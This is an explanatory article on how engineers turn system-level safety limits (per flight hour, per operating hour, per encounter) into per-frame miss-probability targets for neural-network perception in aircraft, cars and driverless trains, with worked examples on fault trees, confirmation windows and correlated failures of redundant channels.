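# Setting per-frame failure-probability targets for learned perception, and how exposure duration affects them

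## What a per-frame miss probability means

A per-frame miss probability is the probability that a detector fails to report an object in front of its sensor in a single frame. The sensor is usually a camera or a lidar, which measures distances with laser light and produces a cloud of points. The detector is a neural network, a program trained on labelled examples rather than programmed with rules for what a pedestrian or a sign looks like. When the detector has a safety function in an aircraft, a car or a train, engineers have to decide how many misses are too many. They start from a limit on an outcome such as the number of accidents per hour of flight or driving, then work back to a figure for a single image. This takes several steps, and the choices made along the way can change the figure by orders of magnitude.

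### Frames, misses and encounters

A *frame* is one input to the detector, either a camera image or a lidar point cloud. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) examine a typical lidar detector. It outputs a three-dimensional box for each car it recognises in a frame, and the path-planning software acts on those boxes. A *false alarm* is a report of an object that does not exist, which may make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. A *miss* is a failure to correctly report an object that is present. A box can lie half on a car and half on the road, so "correctly" needs a criterion. Patel and Jung count a box as correct if the volume it shares with the true box is at least half of the volume the two cover together. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. For example, discarding every box that looks uncertain makes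 false alarms rarer, but some of the discarded boxes are correct, and each of those becomes a miss.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport, and the system warns the crew when the aircraft comes close to one. The warning depends on more than one image. Each approach to a sign is an *encounter*, meaning one occasion on which the system must notice a particular object in time, and it produces many frames. The *detection window*, written n, is the number of those frames available before it is too late to act. It depends on the frame rate, the taxiing speed, the pilot's reaction time, the braking and the distance from which detection has to work. For this aircraft, n is 12.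 A *confirmation rule* combines the 12 results into one by requiring a minimum number of correct detections.

The example contains two failure probabilities that are easy to confuse. The *per-frame miss probability*, p, is the long-run share of sign-containing frames in which the network misses the sign. The *encounter failure probability*, q, is the probability that the system fails to confirm the sign during the whole approach, and only q is directly related to what happens to the aircraft.

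### Probabilities per event and rates per hour

A *safety objective* is the highest acceptable probability or rate of a hazardous failure. In civil aviation, it is stricter for failures with worse consequences. For a failure with minor consequences, such as slightly more work for the crew, Pai cites a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The flight hour is the *exposure*, the amount of operation the limit applies to. Exposure can be a duration or a number of flights or encounters, and the limit can't be interpreted without it.

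A probability per event is a unitless number between 0 and 1, whereas a rate per hour has a unit and can exceed 1. A detector can easily produce forty missed frames in an hour, for example. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend a rate for equipment that continuously controls a dangerous process, and a probability of failure on demand for equipment that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. They also point out that flight-control electronics are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a limit per flight may make more sense for them than a limit per hour.

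The general industrial standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, has both kinds of limit. At its strictest level, according to the table that Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce, a standby function may fail in fewer than one in 10,000 demands, while a continuous function may fail dangerously fewer than 10⁻⁸ times per hour. The second number looks ten thousand times stricter. But suppose a demand arises once in 10,000 hours, a little over a year. One failure in 10,000 demands is then one failure in 100 million hours, which is 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the two limits coincide. To convert one into the other an engineer multiplies the probability per event by the number of events per hour:

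failures per hour = probability of failure per event × events per hour

MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* explains that aviation's regulatory "average probability per flight hour" is the average probability of the failure per flight divided by the average length of a flight. A failure with a probability of 4 × 10⁻³ on a typical four-hour flight counts as 10⁻³ per flight hour, even if all the danger falls within ten minutes of taxiing.

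A learned detector is both a continuous function and an on-demand one. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, observe that a "continuous" function in software is a fast series of separate samples, often hundreds a second. They also mention the household fuse, which continuously lets current flow and breaks the circuit on demand. Similarly, the No Entry detector processes frames all the time, which suggests a failure rate, but its safety function matters only on the few occasions when a sign is ahead, which suggests a failure probability per encounter.

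### Why a network that never changes its answer can have a failure probability

A metal part fails at an unpredictable moment because it wears or cracks, which a trained network does not do. Pai notes that a network is a fixed function once trained, so an identical image always produces an identical response. If the network misses the sign in one image, it will miss it every time that image recurs. It therefore seems odd to say that the network fails with probability 0.1.

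The randomness lies in which images arrive. An aircraft approaches signs at different hours, in different weather and at slightly different angles, and nobody can say in advance which exact image the camera will record next. Each possible image has some probability of turning up, and for each one the network is either right or wrong. Pai's first equation adds up the probabilities of the inputs on which it is wrong. For frames that contain a sign it reads

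p = Σ miss(x) · Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible frames x that contain a sign, Pr(x) is the probability that such a frame is x, and miss(x) equals 1 if the network misses the sign in x and 0 if it does not. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the same kind of quantity for classifiers, with an integral in place of the sum, and give it a frequency reading: it is the share of failures in an endless sequence of inputs, each drawn independently of the others.

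In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld represents a program's inputs as balls in an urn. A ball is white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it does not, and common inputs have more balls than rare ones. Each ball's colour is fixed, but which ball is drawn is random, so there is a probability of drawing a black one. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) make a similar point about a die in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*. Someone who knew the die's exact position, speed and spin at release could calculate which face would land uppermost. The odds of one in six apply when the throw may be any within a wide range.

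Not everyone accepts this reasoning for software. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates, on the grounds that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Daniels and Tudor defend that position. They argue that software does not corrode or wear out, and that the usual models assume the same chance of success on every run, which is often false. One of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows, so that it works 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail on the next run. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then failed on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that such examples violate the conditions for using the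 model.

The counter example has little force for a detector like Pai's network, which keeps no memory between frames. Its response depends only on the current image, so nothing inside it can build up towards a failure. The leap-day example is a stronger objection. It describes a record of past operation that lacked the one input that mattered, and test images collected between May and September would similarly lack snow-covered signs. This is a reason to be careful about the data used to estimate p, but it does not show that p doesn't exist. Butler and Finelli make this distinction in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, but they accept the probability itself, because programs that are simply right or wrong still operate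 in "stochastic environments".

### A property of the detector and its inputs together

Since Pr(x) appears in the equation, p cannot belong to the network alone. An invented example with only four kinds of view makes this visible. (A real network would be right on some low-sun images and wrong on others, so the true sum runs over individual images.)

| View of the sign | Network's response | Share of sign frames, airport A | Share of sign frames, airport B |
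|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | Hit | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Rain | Hit | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Low sun behind the sign | Miss | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Sign partly hidden | Miss | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The same network misses the sign in 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 of the frames at airport A and in 0.30 of the frames at airport B. Ladkin (2015) remarks in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that any program that succeeds on at least one input and fails on at least one other can have any reliability between 0% and 100%, depending on how often each input occurs.

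Measurements on real detectors support this. Patel and Jung chose a threshold for discarding uncertain boxes that kept the share of wrong boxes within a limit under one condition, such as near distance or clear weather, then applied it at far distance and in rain. Counting every frame as separate evidence, they found cases in both new conditions where the share exceeded the limit. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so it is sounder to count each recording as one piece of evidence, but when they did so, they had too little data to decide either way. Their measure concerns false alarms, but a miss probability depends on the mix of inputs for the same reason. They conclude that a target met under one condition should not be assumed to hold under another without a test there.

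Engineers therefore tie any claim about p to an *operating domain*, the documented conditions under which the system is meant to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence that an AI-based system performs safely within its declared domain. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) describes EASA's scheme, in which developers define one domain for the whole system and another for the learned component. The description of a domain also has to cover how often each permitted condition occurs, because p depends on those frequencies. Airports A and B could both lie inside a domain defined as "taxiways in daylight, dry or in rain", and p would still differ by a factor of three between them. *Drift*, a change over time in the distribution of inputs that the deployed detector receives, can alter p even when the network is unchanged.

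### Thirty-six thousand frames an hour

With these terms in place, the conversion from an hourly limit to a limit per frame looks like simple division. Take a limit of one failure in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives this as the general objective for all the systems of an aircraft taken together. Road vehicles lead to a similar figure: *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) starts from one severe accident per 100,000 hours for human drivers, asks for an automated vehicle 10 to 100 times better, and so arrives at one collision in a million to ten million hours. A detector that processes 10 frames a second processes 36,000 in an hour. If every frame contained an object, and every missed frame counted as a failure, the limit per frame would be

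10⁻⁷ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹²

or one miss in about 360 billion frames. The calculation has a precedent. In 1993 Butler and Finelli took a flight-control program that receives 10 inputs a second and may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, and obtained a limit of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

Pai derives a maximum per-frame miss probability of 0.1 for the No Entry detector from a safety objective, so the network may miss the sign in one frame out of ten. This limit is about 36 billion times more lenient than the result of the division.

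A milder limit explains a small part of this. The pilot is still responsible for seeing the signs, so a missing alert is a minor failure, and its objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour instead of 10⁻⁷. Dividing that by 36,000 still gives only 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per frame, and 0.1 is more than three million times higher. Three differences explain the rest of the gap. First, one missed frame does not affect the aircraft, but an approach that ends without an alert might, so the failure to count is the missing alert. Second, the confirmation rule uses twelve frames and tolerates several misses. Third, the detector's actual limit covers one taxi operation, in which the aircraft encounters one or two signs, whereas the division by 36,000 counted every frame of a flight hour.

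## Choosing the system limit and the detector's share of it

The per-frame limit of 0.1 for the No Entry detector comes from a limit on failures of the whole alerting system. Before anyone trains a network, engineers choose the system limit based on what happens to people when the system fails, then decide how much of that limit the detector may use, since cameras, processors and warning displays can fail too.

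### Where system limits come from

Aircraft designers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list how each function can fail, describe the worst credible effect of each failure, and assign the failure to a severity class, which sets the limit on its probability. For large passenger aeroplanes, the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour for minor failures and becomes a hundred times stricter with each step up in severity, ending at 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft. (American guidance for the lightest single-engine aeroplanes relaxes the catastrophic limit to 10⁻⁶.) The limits apply to each type of failure separately. Regulators obtained 10⁻⁹ by dividing the objective of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all of an aircraft's systems together among an assumed hundred failures that could each cause a crash.

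Railway engineers use a *tolerable hazard rate*, the number of hazardous failures allowed per operating hour for one function. European signalling standards group these rates into four safety integrity levels. Level 3 allows up to 10⁻⁷ per hour and level 4, the strictest, up to 10⁻⁸. The standards do not yet specify a level for an obstacle detector on a driverless train in an open network. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, adopt 10⁻⁷ per hour for freight trains with no staff on board, reasoning that a collision with an obstacle endangers fewer people on a freight train than on a passenger train. They also cite a research project, ATO-RISK, which concluded that the required level should be no stricter than 3 and described conditions under which a weaker level might be enough.

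ISO 26262 provides a numerical scale for random hardware faults in road vehicles, but it does not cover a detector that misses a pedestrian while all its electronics work. ISO 21448 covers such failures. It requires manufacturers to define an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derive test targets from it, but does not prescribe a number. EU Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving systems gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation and lets manufacturers justify other measures.

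The usual benchmark is the accident rate of human drivers. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Fabian Oboril and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye calculate this rate for German motorways. In 2019, drivers there caused 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an assumed average of 100 km/h, that is about 2.5 billion hours of driving, or one such accident about every 130,000 hours.

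| Area | Event that the limit or benchmark counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large aeroplane | Minor failure | 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| Large aeroplane | Major failure | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
| Large aeroplane | Hazardous failure | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour |
| Large aeroplane | Catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| Driverless freight train | Detector reports a clear track with an obstacle ahead | 10⁻⁷ per operating hour |
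| Automated road vehicle, EU | Death | 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation |
| Human drivers, German motorways | Accident with severe or fatal injuries | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per driving hour |

10⁻⁷ appears three times in the table, with a different meaning each time. The freight train's limit applies to detector failures, whether or not anyone is hurt, while the EU's figure applies to deaths. A car maker that starts from a limit on deaths can allow the detector to fail more often than 10⁻⁷ per hour, provided it can show what fraction of failures would kill someone.

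### Whether a learned component should have a number

In aircraft without learned components, engineers divide the numerical limit on a failure's probability among sensors, processors and wiring, and assign no failure probability to the software. Software developers have to meet a *development assurance level* instead. The levels run from A, for software whose failure would be catastrophic, through D, for minor failures, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more thorough reviews, tests and records. Engineers use this approach because they view a software fault as a mistake that careful work can find and correct.

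A neural network will still miss some signs even if its developers follow every procedure and write flawless code, because training on a finite set of examples does not produce the right response to every new image. A development assurance level does not determine whether a network that misses 5% of signs is good enough. Pai therefore expects regulators to demand both an assurance level and a numerical target for learned components, and cites a 2024 EASA concept paper that proposes connecting numerical safety objectives to a model's performance metrics. Pai adds that the available guidance does not explain how to get from one to the other.

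SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish many of the technical standards for aircraft, are writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. They formed a joint committee in 2019, and the standard will be numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026 the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion volume of use cases has a target date of June 2027.

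SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a presentation by committee members to American regulators on the seventh draft of the standard. The draft covers only models that train on labelled examples before deployment and do not learn in service. It goes only up to level C, which excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The presentation describes a deployed model as software, and therefore as either correct or incorrect, as in the older standards. It also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are hard to reconcile, but they are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements and one of those requirements is a maximum miss probability. A network with a limit of 10% that misses 8% of frames would then count as correct, though somebody would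 still have to derive the limit.

EASA's rules are also unfinished, so an engineer who assigns a failure-probability target to a detector today is working from drafts and proposals. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal appeared in November 2025, that public comments closed in March 2026, and that the agency had yet to respond to them in September. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will apply these to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a new draft of its concept paper for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

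In work sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) take another route. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* describes a hypothetical system that uses three cameras and a neural network to steer an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. They place the system at level A, beyond the scope of the draft standard, and build a structured argument that its specified behaviour is what its users need, that it behaves as specified, and that anything else it does is harmless. They maintain that engineers cannot judge a model's accuracy in isolation and have to connect it to the hazards of the whole system. This objection applies to a bare accuracy figure, but it has less force against one that engineers derived from a hazard, as in the three examples that follow.

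### An alert that backs up the pilot

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presents the original assessment of the system that contains the No Entry detector. Pai revised that assessment. The system is a single chain. A pre-processing step converts the camera's video into images like those the network was trained on, and the network's results go to the confirmation rule. When that rule confirms a sign, a braking controller sends a message to the flight warning system, which alerts the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes itself, but Pai's analysis covers only the alert. There is no second camera or network, so if any link fails, the whole chain fails.

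Without a warning, an aircraft might enter a one-way taxiway from the wrong end or roll onto a road that crosses the airport. The pilot remains the main protection, and the alert is a backup for when the crew is distracted. The calculation accounts for the pilot only by classifying a missing alert as minor. It does not later multiply the detector's failure probability by the probability that the pilot also misses the sign.

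Changing the pilot's role can therefore have a larger effect than any improvement to the network. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a presentation by the Institute of Flight System Dynamics at the Technical University of Munich, considers a similar sign classifier in three roles. The classifier is at level D if it only announces signs to a pilot in full charge, level C if it can also make an emergency stop that the pilot may override, and level A or B if it guides an aircraft with no pilot. On the scale for large aeroplanes, the system limit per flight hour would be 10⁻³ at level D, 10⁻⁵ at level C, 10⁻⁷ at level B and 10⁻⁹ at level A, with the same camera and network.

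To divide the limit among the components, engineers draw a *fault tree*, which traces the unwanted event at the top back to its possible causes. Where any one of several causes is enough, the branches meet at an OR gate and engineers add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small. Where several causes must coincide, the branches meet at an AND gate and engineers multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the causes are independent.

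The top event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the alert, which either sounds without reason or fails to sound when it should. The flight warning system can cause this, and so can the braking controller, either through a fault of its own or because it receives wrong information from the detector. Another branch covers random failures of other hardware. The tree omits programming errors in the controller and the warning system, following the convention of not giving software a failure probability, but it does assign a probability to the detector's errors. Pai acknowledges that this departs from convention, but argues that even a fixed network has a failure probability when its inputs vary.

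Pai also corrects the original tree, which treated a missing alert as the loss of the alerting function. An alert can be missing while every component is working. This is typical for a learned detector, which can process an image as designed and still miss the sign.

All these causes combine through OR gates, so their shares must add up to no more than the total. Dmitriev and colleagues gave missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this figure to adjust for the number of signs per flight and the length of a flight, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The system must therefore have a probability of at least 0.9998 of confirming a sign that is present.

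This split is a design choice. If three components share a limit of 10⁻³ and the detector is allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴, the other two have 6 × 10⁻⁴ between them. A team with very reliable electronics could give the detector more. Pai notes that a different budget would change the resulting requirements but not the method. Pai also argues that the single chain makes the budget conservative, since a design with a second detector could tolerate more misses from each.

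The budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ covers every way in which the detector can mislead the controller, including confirming a sign that does not exist. Pai considers only approaches in which a sign is present, so the entire budget goes to misses. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are therefore too optimistic until false detections have a share. If the two kinds of error split the budget equally, the limit for missed signs would be 10⁻⁴.

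### From motorway accidents to perception errors

Motorway driving does not divide into encounters as neatly as taxiing does. A car on a motorway has objects around it all the time, and most of them would pose no danger even if the detector missed them. Oboril and colleagues account for this with a product:

accident rate = perception error rate × probability of a dangerous traffic situation

They call a situation dangerous if a perception error in it would cause a collision. They apply the formula to a car following another in a lane, where the situation is dangerous if the car ahead is braking, or if it is slower and would be hit within five seconds. They leave out false alarms because a phantom obstacle would cause a severe collision only if it kept the car braking for about a second while another vehicle was less than 20 metres behind at 130 km/h.

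The traffic probabilities come from HighD, a collection of about 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All speeds | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

A car is thus in a dangerous situation for about a fifth of the time. (The text of the paper once prints the total as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range, but its results follow from 0.199.) To match human drivers, whom the authors credit with one severe accident in 100,000 hours, the detector may make

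10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

severe errors per hour, or one in 20,000 hours. A car ten times safer than a human driver would need 5 × 10⁻⁶. With the more exact benchmark of 130,000 hours, parity requires about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

This calculation assigns the whole accident rate to a single cause. The human figure includes accidents at lane changes and junctions and from every kind of mistake, whereas the 5 × 10⁻⁵ covers only missed vehicles in the same lane. Oboril and colleagues justify leaving out planning errors by assuming that the car obeys Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance. Even so, a manufacturer would have to reserve part of the limit for other situations and other faults, as in the aircraft's fault tree. If a tenth of the limit were assigned to missed vehicles in the same lane, the target would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ just to match human drivers.

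The product also relies on perception errors and dangerous situations being independent, which is doubtful. Dense traffic, for example, brings both more braking and more vehicles that partly hide one another. Dependence can tighten the target by at most a factor of five here, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵, because in the worst case every perception error would happen in a dangerous situation and the factor of 0.199 would become 1. The traffic data also have weaknesses. The distribution of speeds still changed noticeably with each added recording, and the recordings show human drivers, whose following distances an automated car may not share.

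Oboril and colleagues then tested a real detector against the target. They ran PointPillars, a published neural network that finds objects in lidar data, on 25,200 frames (1.4 hours of driving) recorded by Lyft. They looked for misses that could have led to a severe collision if the vehicle ahead had been standing still and the automated car had been driving at the speed limit. They found three, which lasted 17 frames in total, or a little over a second each on average.

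Seventeen frames in 1.4 hours make 12.1 errors per hour. The paper prints this as 12.1 errors per second, but its final result, a severe accident about every 0.4 hours, agrees with the hourly rate. If each of the three episodes counts once, the rate falls to 2.1 per hour, and the predicted time between accidents rises to about 2.3 hours. Counting episodes makes more sense for an accident rate, because a car missed for six frames in a row can be hit only once. The paper acknowledges that its model gives the same error rate for a single miss lasting 500 frames as for a hundred misses lasting 5 frames each, and it describes adding duration as future work.

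The detector's error rate exceeds the target of 5 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour by a factor of about 240,000 when counting frames and about 43,000 when counting episodes. Three episodes are too few for a precise estimate, and the test was unfavourable to the detector. PointPillars is a research model that detects about 90% of objects, it used only one type of sensor, and the assumption about standing vehicles was deliberately pessimistic. The Lyft recordings also do not come from motorways, for which the paper reports finding no sufficiently large public dataset. Even together, these limitations are unlikely to account for four or five orders of magnitude. A production car would have to close most of the gap by combining cameras, lidar and radar, and the benefit would depend on how often they miss the same object.

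### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues instead take the miss probability of existing detectors as given and add redundancy until the system meets the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. They interpret published results as suggesting that neither conventional image processing nor a trained network can miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, and they use 4% in their example. They consider only trains travelling at up to 120 km/h because they found no reliable failure figures for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

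Each module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing (or a second network with different training). A voter reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, so the module fails only if both channels miss it. Three such modules feed a second voter, which brakes the train unless all three report a clear track. The train therefore fails to react only if all six channels miss the same obstacle.

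If the channels fail independently, the calculation is short:

- one channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04
- both channels of a module miss it with probability 0.04² = 0.0016
- all three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle, or an image too degraded to use, occurs twice in 24 hours. With three modules, the hazard rate is then 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, almost 300 times lower than the limit. With one module, the rate would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its inputs.) With two, it would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which narrowly exceeds the limit, so the third module is necessary.

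The 4% is closer to the encounter failure probability q than to the per-frame miss probability p, because the model treats each obstacle as one demand on the system, with one processing cycle and one output from each channel. The model also includes faults in the sensors, communication links and voters, but these mattered little compared with the image classifiers' errors.

The design makes trains less punctual, since a false alarm in any of the six channels stops the train. It also conflicts with current railway standards. EN 50129 lets engineers count redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, and detection failures that a network learned in training are not random in that sense. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that these standards alone cannot support certification, and turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows for failures caused by imperfect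 training.

### When redundant channels miss the same obstacle

The result of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ depends almost entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently. Separate cameras and power supplies make it unlikely that the hardware of two channels will fail at the same time, but they don't help when the obstacle itself is hard to see, such as a dark object between the rails at dusk. All six channels view the same scene in visible light, so an object that is hard for one to detect is likely to be hard for the others.

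As an invented example of the effect, suppose that nine obstacles in ten are easy and no channel ever misses them, while the tenth is hard and each channel misses it with probability 0.4. Each channel still misses 4% of obstacles overall, as before. If the channels fail independently on any given hard obstacle, the probability that all six miss an obstacle is 0.1 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times the earlier figure.

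| How the 4% of misses arise | All six channels miss an obstacle | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All obstacles equally hard, channels independent | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One obstacle in ten is hard, and each channel misses 40% of these | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One obstacle in a hundred is invisible to every channel | about 10⁻² | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

With two obstacles a day, the system meets the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour only if the six channels combined miss fewer than about one obstacle in 800,000. One unusual type of obstacle that no channel detects could by itself cause that many misses, and a test set of ten thousand obstacle images would probably not contain it.

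Gleirscher and colleagues account for failures that may not be independent. They expect fog, snow and sandstorms to affect all cameras together, and rely on the sensors to detect a blank or noisy image and stop the train. This is reasonable for bad weather, because the problem is visible in the image. For the remaining cases, they propose testing whether the two channels of a module are related. An algorithm identifies the pixels that determined each channel's response to an image, and a χ² test, a standard check for association between two variables, shows whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

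The test compares which pixels the two channels rely on, but the calculation depends on how often they miss the same obstacle. Two good channels should often rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so they may look dependent when both are right. Two channels can also use different parts of the image and still miss the same obstacle. A more direct test would count how often both channels miss an obstacle and compare the result with the product of their separate miss rates. In the example with one hard obstacle in ten, two channels would miss 1.6% of obstacles together instead of 0.16%. A few thousand test images would reveal that difference, but they would be too few to detect a shared blind spot of one in 800,000.

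Engineers who combine redundant hardware usually allow for such blind spots by assuming that some fraction of each channel's failures, often a few per cent, affects all channels at once. Even if that fraction were only 1%, it would be too much for the freight train. One per cent of the 4% is 4 × 10⁻⁴, which gives a hazard rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, over 300 times the limit. Adding more camera channels would not lower this figure, but sensors that work on a different principle might. For example, an obstacle that is dark against a dark background can still return a strong radar echo. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest radar and lidar as a further step.

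The No Entry detector has no second channel, but the pilot also looks for the sign, and conditions that are hard for the camera may also be hard for the pilot. Low sun behind a sign can dazzle both. Pai's calculation does not multiply their failure probabilities, so it does not rely on the two failing independently. However, classifying a missing alert as minor assumes that the pilot will normally see the sign without help. If the alert tends to be missing on approaches where the pilot cannot see the sign, assessors may have to reclassify the failure as major, which would make the limit a hundred times stricter on the scale for large aeroplanes.

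## Deciding which misses count as failures

Once the detector has its share of the system limit, engineers have to choose which errors count against it. A detector makes many errors that no passenger would notice. Counting every error makes the target far stricter than counting only those that could lead to a collision.

### One hourly limit, three targets

Suppose that a car's detector is allowed at most 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures per hour. One engineer could divide this limit by the 36,000 frames in an hour, as in the earlier calculation. Another could divide it by the number of safety-critical decisions, such as whether to pull out at a junction, and estimate 100 of them an hour. A third could divide it by the number of dangerous encounters, in which the car will hit something unless the detector reports it in time, and estimate one an hour.

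| Event counted | Events per hour | Highest acceptable failure probability per event |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Safety-critical decision | 100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Dangerous encounter | 1 | 10⁻⁷ |

The results differ by a factor of up to 36,000, although the hourly limit is the same. The per-frame figure limits p, and the per-encounter figure limits q.

Setting a target per encounter requires more evidence than setting one per frame, because it depends on an estimate of how often encounters happen rather than just the frame rate. If a target of 10⁻⁷ per encounter assumes one dangerous encounter an hour and the car meets ten, the target is ten times too lenient. Such estimates vary widely between applications. Gleirscher and colleagues assumed two obstacles a day for their freight train, while the city car described below approaches a stopped car 80 times an hour.

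A single requirement can also mix two ways of counting failures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a component that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The component must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the first condition allows 1,800 errors. If every wrong output counts, the second condition is 1,800 times stricter and makes the first redundant. If an unbroken run of wrong outputs counts as one false classification, a component that was wrong for six minutes straight could still meet both conditions.

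### From a system hazard to a single frame

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a method for deciding which misses to count. The method is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They noticed that existing safety cases for automated driving lacked an argument from perception performance to crash rate. One published template, for example, includes a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, without linking them.

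The method starts from a hazard of the whole vehicle. Analysts list the driving situations in which a wrong action would cause a crash and give each one part of the permitted crash probability. They reserve another part for situations missing from the list. Salay and colleagues suggest using an American catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. This leaves 0.6% for the missing situations, provided automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

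In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped car in a small city at up to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, it has to start braking about 35 metres away to stop comfortably with 4 metres to spare. The hazard is an interruption in braking that lasts too long.

The next step is to find the pattern of misses over time that could cause the hazard. Calculations and simulations gave 0.48 seconds as the shortest dangerous interruption, or five frames at 10 frames a second. However, the detector affects the brakes only through a tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects from one frame to the next and drops a car only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses. The whole approach lasts up to 55 frames, and Salay and colleagues count any approach with 14 or more misses as a crash, whether or not the misses are consecutive. This is cautious, since the tracker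 could keep the car through two separate runs of nine misses.

They then define the single-frame error that contributes to the pattern as the detector's failure to correctly report the nearest car ahead. Any other error in the frame is irrelevant to this hazard.

Finally, they measured how often this error occurs in the situation concerned. They tested the lidar detector PointPillars only on frames with a car ahead, taken from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses there. To allow for sampling error, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval in their calculations instead of the measured rate.

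| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit used in the calculation | 6.7% | 11.0% |
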